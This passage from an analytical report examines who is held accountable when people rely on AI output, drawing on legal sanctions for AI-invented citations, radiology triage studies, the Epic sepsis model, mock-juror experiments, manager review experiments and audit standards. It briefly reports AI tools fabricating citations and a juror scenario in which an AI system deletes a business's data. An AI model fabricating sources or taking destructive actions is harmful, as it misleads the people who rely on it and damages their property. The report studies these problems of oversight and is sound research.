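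In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the US Supreme Court held that a lawyer who signed could not leave this inquiry to a trusted subordinate or partner, and that a court could punish only the individual who signed, not the firm. A 1993 amendment kept the personal duty but made firms share responsibility for their lawyers' breaches in all but exceptional circumstances.

Lawyers who supervise others have separate duties under the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which bind lawyers once a state adopts them. Rule 5.1 requires partners and managers to make reasonable efforts to have measures in place so that the firm's lawyers follow the rules. Anyone who directly supervises another lawyer must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the lawyer follows them. Supervisors are also responsible for someone else's breach if they ordered or approved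 it, or knew about it in time to prevent the damage and did nothing. Rule 5.3 imposes similar duties for work done by non-lawyers, including outside services. In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the association's ethics committee applied both rules to generative AI, saying that managers should set clear policies on its use and supervisors should make sure that staff have training and follow the policies.

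*Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a prisoner's lawsuit in Alabama, tested what such a policy is worth. The law firm Butler Snow had a written AI policy and had warned its lawyers about invented citations. One of its partners nevertheless added citations from ChatGPT to two motions without checking them, and two colleagues whose names were on the motions did not check them either. The judge publicly reprimanded all three, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She thought that fines had not been enough to deter other lawyers. She did not punish the firm, because she found that it had acted reasonably to prevent the misconduct. (She used the court's general powers, since Rule 11 does not cover motions about the exchange of evidence.)

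The policy therefore protected the firm but not the people who ignored it. That is fair if the firm enforced the policy. But this arrangement also gives firms a reason to write strict policies and then leave lawyers to break them under deadline pressure, knowing the blame will stay with the individuals. The High Court's promise to ask what managing partners actually did seems a better safeguard than checking only that a policy exists.

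### What a signature does

Several people contributed to each of these errors, and in Ayinde nobody could say which tool was involved. A signature makes these uncertainties matter less because it identifies in advance one person who has to answer if the document is wrong. The client or the court doesn't have to reconstruct who used which chatbot and what they entered. The signer knows this and so has a reason to check the document. Auditors work on a similar principle when they sign an opinion that draws on the work of a large team.

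Deloitte's name on a report provides less accountability than a barrister's signature. The firm repaid money, which an individual barrister might struggle to do, but the public still does not know which partner was responsible or what that partner had checked. Management consultants also need no licence, so a client unhappy with the firm's internal discipline has no professional regulator to turn to, as the complainant in Newfoundland found. Requiring a named partner to certify that someone had opened every source would bring consulting closer to the courts' approach. A careful junior could check a few hundred references in perhaps a week, a small expense on a contract worth A$440,000.

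Holding the signers in Alabama responsible does not seem unfair, even though signatures become routine and people sign things they haven't read, as happened there. The signers could have found the false cases in minutes with databases they used every day, so they had the control that Elish's operators often lacked.

### What checking the page cannot find

All of this works because a false citation can be looked up. Opposing lawyers found the ones in Ayinde, and an academic who knew the field found Deloitte's. If an AI tool leaves out the precedent that would decide the case, nothing in the brief shows the omission, as with the missing insolvency notice in the supplier example.

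Lawyers have some protection against an AI tool's omissions. They can search a citator, a database that lists every later case that mentions a given decision, without using the tool. The other side also has a strong incentive to find what they missed. Rule 11 can apply to some omissions too, because an argument may have no basis in existing law if a binding precedent plainly rules it out.

The duty of candor to the court offers limited protection when an AI tool misses a precedent. Model Rule 3.3 requires a lawyer to disclose a binding precedent that directly contradicts the client's case if the other side hasn't mentioned it, but only if the lawyer knows about it. The rule therefore doesn't apply when the lawyer is unaware of a precedent because the AI tool didn't find it. Failing to search properly may still count as incompetence or negligence, but someone first has to notice that the precedent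 was missing.

Under Formal Opinion 512, a lawyer who wants AI summaries of many long contracts may not have to read every contract if he has first tested the tool on a smaller set by comparing its summaries with the originals. This is sensible because it tests for omissions directly, but small tests can mislead. If a tool misses one important clause in twenty and the test set contains ten such clauses, the tool still has about a 60% chance of finding all ten, and the lawyer would then conclude that it was reliable.

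Consultants' clients are in a weaker position, since they have no opponent looking for gaps and often no equivalent of a citator. In the Australian case, almost all the public scrutiny went to the footnotes, which outsiders could check. But Deloitte used the approved AI tool to analyse the code of a system that can cut people's welfare payments. There is no evidence that the tool missed a defect, but if it did, someone would have had to go back to the code to find it, because checking the references would not have revealed it.

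## Medical imaging: who is blamed when the AI misses a finding

Missed warnings are easier to study in hospitals than in consulting, because when an AI system misses a finding on a scan, the error is often discovered when the patient falls ill. The patient may then sue, and someone has to decide whether the radiologist (the doctor who interprets scans) was at fault. These systems only score images, so they are much simpler than AI agents, but people rely on both in much the same way, taking the absence of a warning to mean that nothing is wrong.

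### How a triage system works

An AI triage system scores each scan for the likelihood of disease. If the score is above a threshold, the system flags the case, so a patient with a possible brain bleed moves to the top of the radiologist's list. Lower-scoring scans wait their turn, but in the usual arrangement a radiologist still reads them. Researchers have also proposed an alternative called rule-out, mainly for breast screening, in which no radiologist reads the low-scoring scans.

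Experienced readers seem to take the absence of an AI flag as reassurance, though it only means that the score fell below a threshold somebody chose. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eye movements of ten readers from England's NHS breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers interpreted 60 mammograms (breast X-rays) without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial tool that marked suspicious areas, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The tool failed to mark the cancer in 14 cases. In those cases, the readers found a median of 71% of the cancers without the tool and 39% with it, according to Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026).

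When the tool raised a false alarm, the same readers were more likely to clear the patient correctly than when they worked alone. In this test, then, the main danger was the tool failing to mark a real finding. The researchers used one vendor's software, and the readers had little experience working with AI. The test also contained far more AI mistakes than a normal day's screening would.

### Why nobody rechecks the unflagged scans

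Suppose a hospital scans 10,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease. The AI system has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it flags 90% of the patients with the disease. Its specificity is also 90%, meaning it leaves 90% of the patients without the disease unflagged.

| | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

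The false omission rate is the share of unflagged scans that show the disease. Here it is 10 out of 8,920, or about 0.11%, so a reviewer would have to reread about 892 scans to find one missed case. At five minutes a scan, that would take 74 hours. One in 12 flagged scans is a real case, so the same reviewer would find one every hour by reading those.

Even 892 is optimistic, because it holds only if the reviewer spots every case she is shown. If she found 71% of them, as the unaided NHS readers did, she would need to reread about 1,260 scans for each case she found. If the missing flag lowered her detection rate as much as it lowered those readers', she would need to reread nearly 2,300.

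Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, simulated a rule-out system on 114,229 past mammograms from one institution in San Francisco. With a cautious threshold, the system excluded 41,127 mammograms from radiologist review, and 49 of those patients had cancer, about one in 839. Radiologists working without AI had caught 30 of the 49 and missed the other 19. The paper therefore separates a gross false omission rate, which counts all 49, from a net rate, which counts only the 30 that would be newly missed if the hospital adopted the system.

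Rereading also sends patients without cancer for further tests. With a looser threshold, the simulated system excluded three-quarters of the mammograms, including 141 in which radiologists had caught cancer. To catch those 141 cancers, the radiologists had called back 5,944 patients, 5,803 of whom had no cancer.

Rule-out can still be worthwhile. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a Spanish study in which radiologists left about two-thirds of mammograms unread and still found 15% more cancers, although they also called back nearly 15% more patients. However, a hospital that adopts such a system can predict roughly how many cases it will miss, though not which ones.

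That matters for blame. Under rule-out, the radiologist never sees the missed scan, so the people who chose the threshold should answer for it. In the usual arrangement the hospital pays her to read every scan, and a missing flag doesn't excuse her from looking. But in the worked example, she would see about 891 correct silences for every wrong one, and the hospital put the tool on her screen knowing this. If she misses a faint abnormality after weeks in which the tool's silence has always been right, the hospital shares the fault. It could have shown her the tool's result only after she had recorded her own, or had someone reread a random sample of unflagged scans. (Auditors have rules for how large such a sample should be.)

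### The Epic sepsis model

In the worked example, the lack of a warning from the AI cuts the chance of disease from one in 100 to one in 892. Hospitals have also relied on systems where the lack of a warning was very weak evidence that a patient was well. Epic, whose patient-record software many American hospitals use, supplied a model that scored inpatients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it with little independent evidence that it worked.

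In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested a sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. The model missed 1,709 of these cases, a sensitivity of 33%, and raised alerts on 18% of all stays. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis.

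These figures imply a false omission rate of about 5.4%, meaning that about one in 18 unflagged stays involved sepsis. Across all stays, flagged or not, the rate was one in 15. A missing alert was therefore almost no reason for a nurse to feel reassured, but she couldn't have known that from the bedside. The hospital could have found out by reviewing the records of 100 unflagged patients, about five of whom would be expected to have had sepsis. It would be unfair to blame the nurse for trusting a tool that her employer had switched on without such a check. Epic responded to the study by saying that hospitals needed to tune the model before using it, which also puts much of the duty on the hospital.

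Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, found that Epic's sepsis model did little better than chance when they counted only scores from before doctors had begun to act on their own suspicions. Some of its apparent successes had relied on signs that a doctor was already worried, such as an order for a blood test. In 2022 Epic released a second version, which it recommends training on each hospital's own patients. Results from one hospital may therefore be a poor guide to how the new version performs at another, so each hospital has to test its own.

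### What mock jurors decided

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, which appeared in the journal NEJM AI in 2025, Brown University psychologist Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how a jury might divide the blame. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 members of the public considered hypothetical lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions. One version did not mention AI. In two, the AI had also missed the abnormality, and in the other two, the AI had caught it. One version in each pair also gave the AI's error rate.

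The team's second experiment, published in Nature Health in March 2026, used only the brain bleed case. *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, from one co-author's university, Penn State, explains that the AI flagged the scan in both versions. The radiologist read the scan either once, after seeing the flag, or twice, before and after seeing it. The preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, gives the exact counts.

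| What jurors read about the brain bleed | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| 2025: no AI | 56% |
| 2025: AI also missed it | 50% |
| 2025: AI also missed it, and jurors learned its false omission rate | About 33% |
| 2025: AI caught it, radiologist disagreed | Nearly 75% |
| 2026: AI caught it, radiologist read the scan once | 74.7% (106 of 142) |
| 2026: AI caught it, radiologist read the scan before and after | 52.9% (74 of 140) |

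The radiologist got little protection from the AI also missing the bleed. The difference between 56% and 50% could easily be chance, since at most about 270 jurors read each version. They seem to have judged her much as they would have if the hospital had no AI, which is defensible if her job was to read every scan herself.

They were much harsher when she had overruled a correct flag. Dismissing warnings is a large part of a radiologist's work, though it is understandable that jurors blamed her for dismissing a correct one. In the worked example, 990 of the 1,080 flags are false, and she has to overrule all of them or send healthy people for more tests. Jurors don't see the hundreds she overruled correctly. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a survey of 65 radiologists, only 3.1% said they trusted their brain-bleed tool when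 it conflicted with their first impression, and fewer than a fifth found the number of false alarms acceptable.

Jurors blamed the radiologist less when they were told the AI's error rates. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, the experiment used a false omission rate (the share of unflagged scans that do contain an abnormality) of 1% and a false discovery rate (the share of flags that are wrong) of 50%. Bernstein's explanation is that people tend to think of AI as magic, and sympathise more with a radiologist who contradicts it once they learn that it makes mistakes. That could explain the result for a radiologist who overruled a flag, but it is less clear why knowing the error rates would help one who agreed with the AI. Perhaps jurors inferred that a bleed must have been hard to see if the AI missed it, since the AI is right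 99% of the time when it flags nothing.

A lawyer could also mislead a jury with a false omission rate. If one patient in 100 has a disease, a system that never flags anyone has a false omission rate of 1%. Jurors can't interpret the figure unless they also know how common the disease is.

### Reading the scan before seeing the AI's answer

The second experiment suggests that the order of work affects blame. When the radiologist had read the scan before and after seeing the flag, jurors were about as lenient as those in the first experiment who had read nothing about AI. Unlike the radiologist in the other version, this one had both read the scan twice and formed an opinion before seeing the flag. According to the preprint, either difference could explain the result.

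The patient suffered the same brain damage in both versions, so jurors were rewarding the radiologist for her method. That is fair if the method catches more bleeds in general, which the experiment did not test. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that the experiment also didn't test the double read in cases where the AI misses the abnormality. The eye-tracking study gives a better medical reason for reading the scan first, since the AI's failure to flag a finding can't make a radiologist less attentive before she sees its output.

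Reading a scan twice takes longer, and in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein treats this as a trade-off that each practice has to settle for itself. His colleague Grayson Baird is more worried that radiologists will instead respond to legal risk by no longer disagreeing with the AI. A radiologist who accepts every flag protects herself in court but exposes her patients to unnecessary scans and anxiety.

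In AJMC's *AI in Radiology* (2026), Bernstein and his co-author Brian Sheppard, a law professor, also recommend careful documentation. This is advice, not an experimental result. The experiment's mock jurors were told as fact that the radiologist had read the scan twice, but a real defendant would have to prove it, ideally with a record of her first opinion, time-stamped by the software before the AI's result appeared. That record would count against her if she had first seen the bleed and then changed her mind because the AI did not flag it.

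### From mock jurors to courts

Radiologists get sued over missed findings. AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs* reports an analysis of nearly 400,000 malpractice cases over 30 years, in which 71.3% of radiology claims involved diagnostic errors, compared with 27.6% in other specialties. But most claims settle privately, and those that reach trial take years. Hypothetical cases are a reasonable way to get evidence sooner. They may also be relevant to settlements, because lawyers base their offers partly on what they expect a jury to do.

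The experiments are better evidence that an AI flag affects people's judgments than of how often real juries would side with the patient. Because participants were randomly assigned, the flag itself, rather than differences between the groups, likely raised the share siding with the patient from about half to nearly three-quarters. But real juries might not find against a radiologist who overruled the AI three-quarters of the time. The participants judged a short written account, while real jurors hear competing experts and argue with each other before they vote. Real jurors may also see the scan. *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, a review of diagnostic mistakes, quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin on how hard it is to convince jurors to excuse a radiologist for missing something they can see themselves once a lawyer has pointed it out.

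Many countries don't use juries for these cases. In Germany, judges rely heavily on medical experts whom the court appoints. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, compared 1,202 American and 1,358 German members of the public with 248 German physicians. All of them judged a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI system's advice on a chemotherapy dose, after which the patient came to harm. The study repeated an American experiment by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*

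When the AI recommended the standard dose, all three groups thought it more reasonable to accept its advice than to reject it. American participants rated acceptance at 5.45 out of 7 and rejection at 4.74, and German physicians rated them at 6.03 and 5.31. Americans and German physicians also judged a non-standard dose less harshly if the AI had recommended it, so their ratings reflected the advice itself as well as whether the doctor followed standard care. German members of the public made no clear distinction. When the AI recommended a non-standard dose, every group rated accepting and rejecting the advice as about equally reasonable.

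So the penalty for overruling AI may not be limited to juries. The evidence is still thin, because the participants judged a single cancer case, and the researchers excluded nearly half of the American recruits, who had either not finished the study or failed attention checks. The AI also gave definite advice in every version, so the study doesn't show how people judge cases where the AI says nothing.

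### From radiologists to other workplaces

In the radiology experiments, the radiologist was the defendant and jurors could only decide for or against her. Most workplaces have more people to blame. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) let 199 American mock jurors divide the fault in cases involving generative AI, including one in which a system deleted a business's data. Jurors could first assign percentages of the fault to the victim, the user, the company that provided the AI and the AI system itself. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and asked the jurors to divide the fault again without it.

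About 36% of participants had given the AI some of the blame in at least one case. One participant gave 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. With the AI removed, this participant raised the victim's share to 25% and the user's to 45%, and lowered the company's to 30%. If the company had taken over the AI's share, it would have had 55%. In 73% of the judgments that had blamed the AI, at least some of its share went to the user or the victim. Part of that is arithmetic, since removing one party makes everyone else's percentage larger. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed for this, 27% of the judgments still shifted blame to the user or victim.

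This looks like a mild version of the moral crumple zone. In the supplier example, it would shift blame for the missing insolvency notice towards the analyst who ran the agent. But none of the four cases involved a missed warning, and people who are angry with an AI for deleting files may feel differently about one that left something out.

Another difference makes the radiology results a poor guide to blaming office workers. A radiologist who opens an unflagged scan can see the whole image, while the procurement manager has only the agent's summary. Even if jurors are right to expect a radiologist to notice what the AI missed, they would be wrong to expect the same of the manager unless someone had given him the files and time to read them.

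Medical records come closer to his situation, because doctors increasingly review notes that AI has drafted. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a paper on omissions in such notes, collects results from earlier studies of human reviewers. In one study that used planted mistakes, physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the omissions. They did no better on factual errors, which suggests that omissions are not always harder to catch than false statements. In another, clinicians found only about half of the omissions, even though they had the source document the AI had used. The two studies used different material, so they are only loosely comparable.

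## Managers who review an AI agent's documents: what experiments found

Some companies give their AI agents names, job titles and a place on the organisation chart. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether managers check a document differently when they believe an "AI employee" wrote it. The label made no detectable difference for most managers, but those at firms that already list agents on their charts caught fewer errors and asked for more help when they saw the label.

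### The experiment

Researchers from Boston University and the consulting firm BCG surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance. Of these, 23% said their company listed AI agents on an organisation or workflow chart. In January 2026, 857 of the participants returned to review five documents with planted errors, and the researchers analysed responses from the 813 who passed an attention check.

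Human resources managers read job descriptions, and finance managers read budgets. Each manager had 20 minutes to get through as many of five documents as possible. Managers in the same field saw the same documents, and only the introduction differed. A random third read that they had drafted the documents themselves with an AI tool. Another third read that the author was ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them, and the rest read that the author was Alex, a human employee who reported to them.

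In the full sample, the label had no statistically significant effect on any main outcome. But all three groups missed more than half of the planted errors on average. Managers in the tool group caught 41%, and the other two groups were within a percentage point of that, even though all the participants review such documents at least every quarter. They may have had less time than they would take at work, but a company that relies on a manager's approval as its main safeguard should probably worry more about the low catch rate than about what it calls its agents.

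### Firms that list agents on their charts

The label did matter among managers whose firms already put agents on an organization chart. The right-hand column below shows the average for the tool label plus the estimated effect of the AI-employee label.

| Managers at firms with agents on a chart | AI tool | AI employee |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | 37% | 30% |
| Combined accuracy score (F1) | 0.44 | 0.37 |
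| Asked for a further review when asking could cost them | 50% | 72% |
| Accountability the manager accepted | 51% | 42% |
| Accountability the manager gave to the AI system | 19% | 27% |

The human-employee label produced no comparable fall in accuracy, so trust in a subordinate alone does not explain the managers' behavior. They also seem to have been mostly unaware that they were checking less. In the survey, 66% of managers at these firms said they review AI-generated content more thoroughly, compared with 59% at other firms.

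Managers assigned accountability by dividing 100 points among themselves, their team, their organisation's leadership and the AI system. Wiles and colleagues call the shift towards the AI an "accountability wedge", a gap between the party people hold responsible and the parties who can face consequences. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass relays an example from a manager whose firm has an agent named Kevin. When something goes wrong there, people ask why Kevin made a mistake.

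### Why the published figures differ

The reported fall in error detection ranges from 16% to 18%. The 16% figure comes from the March 2026 version of the paper, and HCAMag reports about the same figure from a July version. The 16% refers to the F1 score, which combines recall, the share of planted errors that a manager flagged, and precision, the share of a manager's flags that were real errors. F1 is twice the product of recall and precision divided by their sum. A manager can therefore get a lower score by missing errors or by flagging things that were correct.

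HeadTopics' *「AI社員」が作った資料、人の書類よりチェックが甘くなる？*, a Japanese news summary of a version with a different subtitle, gives the fall as 17%. *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, BCG's summary of a Harvard Business Review article by Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026), reports 18% fewer errors identified. Neither summary explains its figure, but small changes in the baseline are enough to produce this range. A seven-point fall is 16% of a baseline of 44, 17% of 41 and 18% of 39. If "error detection" means the share of errors caught, the March figures give a 19% fall, because recall fell by seven points from 37%.

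The seven-point figure is therefore better to remember than any of the percentages. More seriously, BCG's summary mentions a study of more than 1,200 managers but omits that the effect appeared in only a minority of them.

### How far to trust the subgroup

The paper does not report how many managers in the subgroup saw each label. If 23% of the 813 managers worked at firms with agents on a chart, the subgroup had about 187 managers, or roughly 62 per label. Only 713 managers submitted documents that the researchers could score, which would leave about 55 per label for the accuracy results.

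Estimates from groups of that size are very uncertain. The AI-employee label lowered the F1 score by 8.4 points more at these firms than at others, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 16 points. The result on requests for further review is more certain (25 points more, with an interval of about 8 to 42). The interval for how much accountability managers accepted just includes zero.

It is also unclear whether the researchers planned this comparison. Bedard (2026) registered the experiment publicly, in *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, before managers reviewed any documents. The entry lists the outcomes and an expected sample of about 260 managers per label, but it does not mention organisation charts, and the detailed analysis plan is not public. The researchers had asked about charts in the first survey, and they have a sensible theory of why a label should matter only where people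 take it seriously. But that survey covered many other things, and a team that finds no overall effect can usually find one in some subgroup. Wiles and colleagues also split the sample by daily AI use, technology industry and firm size, and none of these splits showed the same pattern.

The labels also differed in more than the word "employee". Managers in the tool group read that they had used the tool themselves and had started only recently. Those in the AI-employee group read that ALEX-3 had drafted the documents and had been on their team for six months. Some of the effect could come from familiarity, or from the difference between checking your own draft and somebody else's, so renaming an agent might not restore careful checking. The result is still useful because companies that adopt AI employees change these things together.

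The researchers randomised the label but not which firms put agents on their organisation charts, so the experiment also doesn't show that the charts cause the problem. The firms that had put agents on a chart were larger and keener on AI, and their managers were more junior.

### Escalation as a substitute for checking

The managers who caught fewer errors also asked more often for someone else to check the work. Wiles told HCAMag that they were "kicking it down the road". A later version of the paper calls this the "hot potato effect", according to HeadTopics.

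Managers chose twice whether to ask for further review. The first time, asking was free, and 98% of managers in the tool group at firms without agents on a chart did so. When nearly everyone asks, the company can't use the requests to identify which documents need attention. The second time, managers who asked gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if they had caught more than half. Those who didn't ask kept the tickets they had. Only 45% of the same group asked under these terms. The effect of the AI-employee label was clear only in this second version.

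Calling this a "cost" is slightly misleading, because managers who had reviewed badly gained from escalating. Since managers caught well under half of the errors on average, escalating was probably the right choice for most of them. By the experiment's scoring, managers at firms with agents on a chart made the right choice about 17 points more often under the AI-employee label than under the tool label. This makes the behaviour look less like shirking than the term "hot potato" suggests, but it does not prove that these managers had better judgement, since people who catch fewer errors and escalate more will score well on this measure anyway.

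The extra escalation may make up for the weaker checking, depending on how many errors the second reviewer catches, which the researchers did not study. Suppose the second reviewer catches 37% of the errors the first one missed. Under the tool label, the first reviewer catches 37 of 100 errors, and a second review would raise the total to 60. Half of the managers ask for one, so the average is about 49. Under the AI-employee label, the first reviewer catches 30, and a second review would raise the total to 56. Because 72% of managers ask for one, the average is again about 49. The company catches about the same number of errors but pays for 22 more second reviews per 100 first reviews.

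That case is optimistic, because the errors left after a first review tend to be harder to catch, and a second reviewer who assumes the document has already been checked may read it quickly. If she catches only 20% of what remains, the averages are about 43 and 40, and the company pays more for a worse result. Including a note of what the first reviewer checked when escalating the document would help, because the second reviewer wouldn't have to guess.

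### When accountability makes people check

Managers checked less and also accepted less accountability, which fits older research on automation. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick used a simulated flight task with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong or silent. People showed less automation bias when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. By that logic, a company would do better to judge reviewers on those things than mainly on how fast they clear their queue.

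Wiles and colleagues did not test whether managers checked less because they felt less accountable. They asked managers about accountability after the review, so the label may instead have affected checking and accountability separately.

Accountability also works better when people know what to check. Skitka's participants had other instruments that could show them the aid was wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing AI agents, participants often ran tests and inspected outputs without producing the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot.

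The sample is small, but managers in the labelling experiment also reported no measurable drop in confidence under the AI-employee label, even in the subgroup that caught fewer errors. Asking reviewers how sure they are would therefore be a poor way to find the approvals that need a second look.

People may also check too little for rational reasons. *Delegation and Verification under AI* presents a mathematical model of a worker who puts in the effort of checking while the employer bears much of the harm from errors. In the model, such a worker may delegate too much and check too little without any bias, and small differences in the ability to verify can lead to very different behaviour. This is a theoretical result rather than a measurement, but if the model is right, training people to recognise automation bias will do little for a manager who checks too little because she gets no credit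 for the time it takes.

### The capacity argument

Holding reviewers accountable doesn't help if they don't have time to check the work. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue in *The Responsibility Vacuum* that once agents produce more than people can check, people keep approving the work as a formality, and nobody can properly answer for individual decisions. Their example is software development, where agents write code changes, automated tests run on each change, and a person approves the result.

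A person has authority over a decision if they have the formal right to make it. They have capacity if, in the time available, they can understand the decision and how it might go wrong well enough to take responsibility for it. That requires attention and access to the underlying material. A "responsibility vacuum" exists when a decision has taken effect and nobody had both authority and capacity.

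A reviewer can understand everything she approves if the number of decisions that need approval each day is no larger than the number she can properly check. Agents working in parallel can increase the number of decisions almost without limit, while the capacity to check them grows only as fast as the company hires. Romanchuk and Bondar claim that when the ratio of decisions to checking capacity passes some threshold, which depends on the work, checking stops playing any real part in the decision.

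If an agent produces 300 items a day and each takes 10 minutes to check, checking them all takes 50 hours. A reviewer who did nothing else for eight hours a day could check 48, so the company would need seven full-time reviewers. If it has only one, she could spend 96 seconds on each item, or check 48 properly and approve the other 252 unread. Either way, the company's records would show 300 approvals under her name.

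Even at four minutes per item, the company would need 20 hours of review a day. Managers in the labelling experiment had four minutes per document if they got through all five, and they missed most of the errors, though budgets and job descriptions may be harder to check than what the agent produces. If reviewers escalated 72% of the 300 items instead of 50%, someone else would have 66 more to check, which would add 11 hours a day at ten minutes each.

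Romanchuk and Bondar also argue that adding automated tests makes the problem worse, because a busy reviewer will look at the green ticks, which is quicker than reading the code, and over time will stop reading the code. This is plausible, but automated checks can also save reviewers time. For example, a tool that opens the source behind each claim in a supplier summary would let a reviewer check more claims in the same time. Which effect is larger must depend on the tool, and the paper has no data on it.

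### What is argued and what is measured

The sums above are arithmetic, and they hold for any company that uses its own numbers. Romanchuk and Bondar also claim that review collapses at a threshold. They say this conclusion follows from their assumptions and needs no empirical validation, and their examples are schematic. But whether review collapses or gradually gets worse depends on how people behave, which nobody can settle by definition. If it gradually gets worse, a company running slightly over capacity has a manageable problem.

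The argument also depends heavily on the assumptions that the company favours output over careful checking, requires a person to approve each item, and gives nobody responsibility for the batch. A company that hires seven reviewers, or limits the agent to 48 items a day, has no responsibility vacuum. So it doesn't follow that responsibility disappears. Whoever decided to send 300 items a day to one reviewer had authority over that decision and could have calculated how long the reviews would take. It seems fair to ask that person to answer for the errors the reviewer missed.

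Romanchuk and Bondar accept part of this. They say companies could limit the agent's output to what people can check, make someone responsible for whole batches or the whole system, or let the system act without individual approval and make the organisation liable. All three options have drawbacks, but each is more honest than having someone sign off on 300 items when they had time to read only 48.

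Reviewers may also get worse at catching errors as they use agents more. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe "approval fatigue", in which users who face a stream of requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. They also argue that people who rely on agents gradually lose the skills they need to oversee them. Their position paper draws on other people's research, some of it self-reports from software developers, so it is weak evidence of how fast this happens. If they are right, a company whose reviewers took 10 minutes per item in January can't assume that they will catch as many errors in the same time in December.

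Missed warnings are also a harder problem than the capacity argument suggests. G counts only the items that the agent sends for approval, so hiring all seven reviewers would not reveal the missing insolvency notice.

According to *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), researchers still need to establish how many agents one expert can reliably oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors. A company could test its own reviewers' limit by planting errors in their queue, as Wiles did, adding a few summaries with a warning deliberately removed, and raising the daily volume until the reviewers start to miss these problems.

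## Audit: rules for relying on work that someone else prepared

An auditor who signs an opinion on a large company's accounts has personally examined very little of the evidence behind them. Junior staff did most of the testing, often on reports from the company's own systems. Regulators have therefore written detailed rules on who reviews whose work, what record the reviewer must keep, and how to test a report before relying on it. The rule on testing reports matters most for AI agents because it covers omissions as well as errors.

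### Who reviews the work

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of companies listed in the United States. Under its standard *AS 1201*, the engagement partner, who leads the audit, is responsible for all of it. She can ask colleagues to help supervise the staff, but their help does not reduce her responsibility.

Supervisors must explain what each procedure is for, tell staff to report significant problems, and review their work. The review has to establish that the person did and documented the work, that the procedure achieved its objective, and that the results support the conclusion. A reviewer who checks the twelve statements in the supplier summary has mostly checked the results. If the objective was to find every insolvency notice, the summary fails because it missed at least one, even though all twelve statements are true.

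The partner must review enough of the file to decide whether the significant judgements were right and whether the team dealt properly with the problems it found, but she doesn't have to reread everything. Supervision should be closer where a serious error is more likely or the person doing the work is less skilled. Every member of the team also has a personal duty to raise concerns about significant matters with the appropriate people. A similar duty is at issue in the West Midlands case, where the police watchdog alleges that the staff member did nothing to keep false information out of later briefings.

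Many other countries base their rules on international standards. ISA 220 (Revised), the international standard on managing audit quality, requires the partner to be involved enough throughout the audit to judge the team's conclusions for herself. Its guidance lists automation bias as one thing that can weaken an auditor's scepticism. The partner must also make sure that the team has the skills and time for the job, and act if it does not. Few companies have an equivalent rule for their agents. Under ISA 220, a partner whose reviewer received 300 items a day but could check only 48, as in the earlier example, would be at fault for the staffing even before anyone missed an error.

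A second senior auditor, the engagement quality reviewer, looks at the team's most important judgements. Under the PCAOB's AS 1220, this reviewer must come from outside the team, and the firm cannot release its opinion until she approves. With limited exceptions for small firms, she can't have led either of the company's two previous audits. She does not repeat the audit, so she is more likely to catch a bad judgement than to find a document the whole team missed. The supplier summary probably doesn't justify a second reviewer every week, but somebody independent could reasonably examine the decision to make advance payments depend on it.

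### What the file has to show

AS 1215, the PCAOB's documentation standard, requires the audit file to be clear enough for an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit to understand what the team did, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded. The file must also show who did the work, who reviewed it and the dates. The PCAOB has cut the maximum time for assembling the final file from 45 days to 14, according to the SEC, the US securities regulator, so auditors have less time to improve the paperwork afterwards.

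The supplier file would fail this test. It contains a summary and a reviewer's initials, so a stranger couldn't tell which folders the agent searched or whether the reviewer opened any documents. For the file to pass, the manufacturer would need to record the agent's instructions and version, the files the agent opened and failed to open, and what the reviewer checked.

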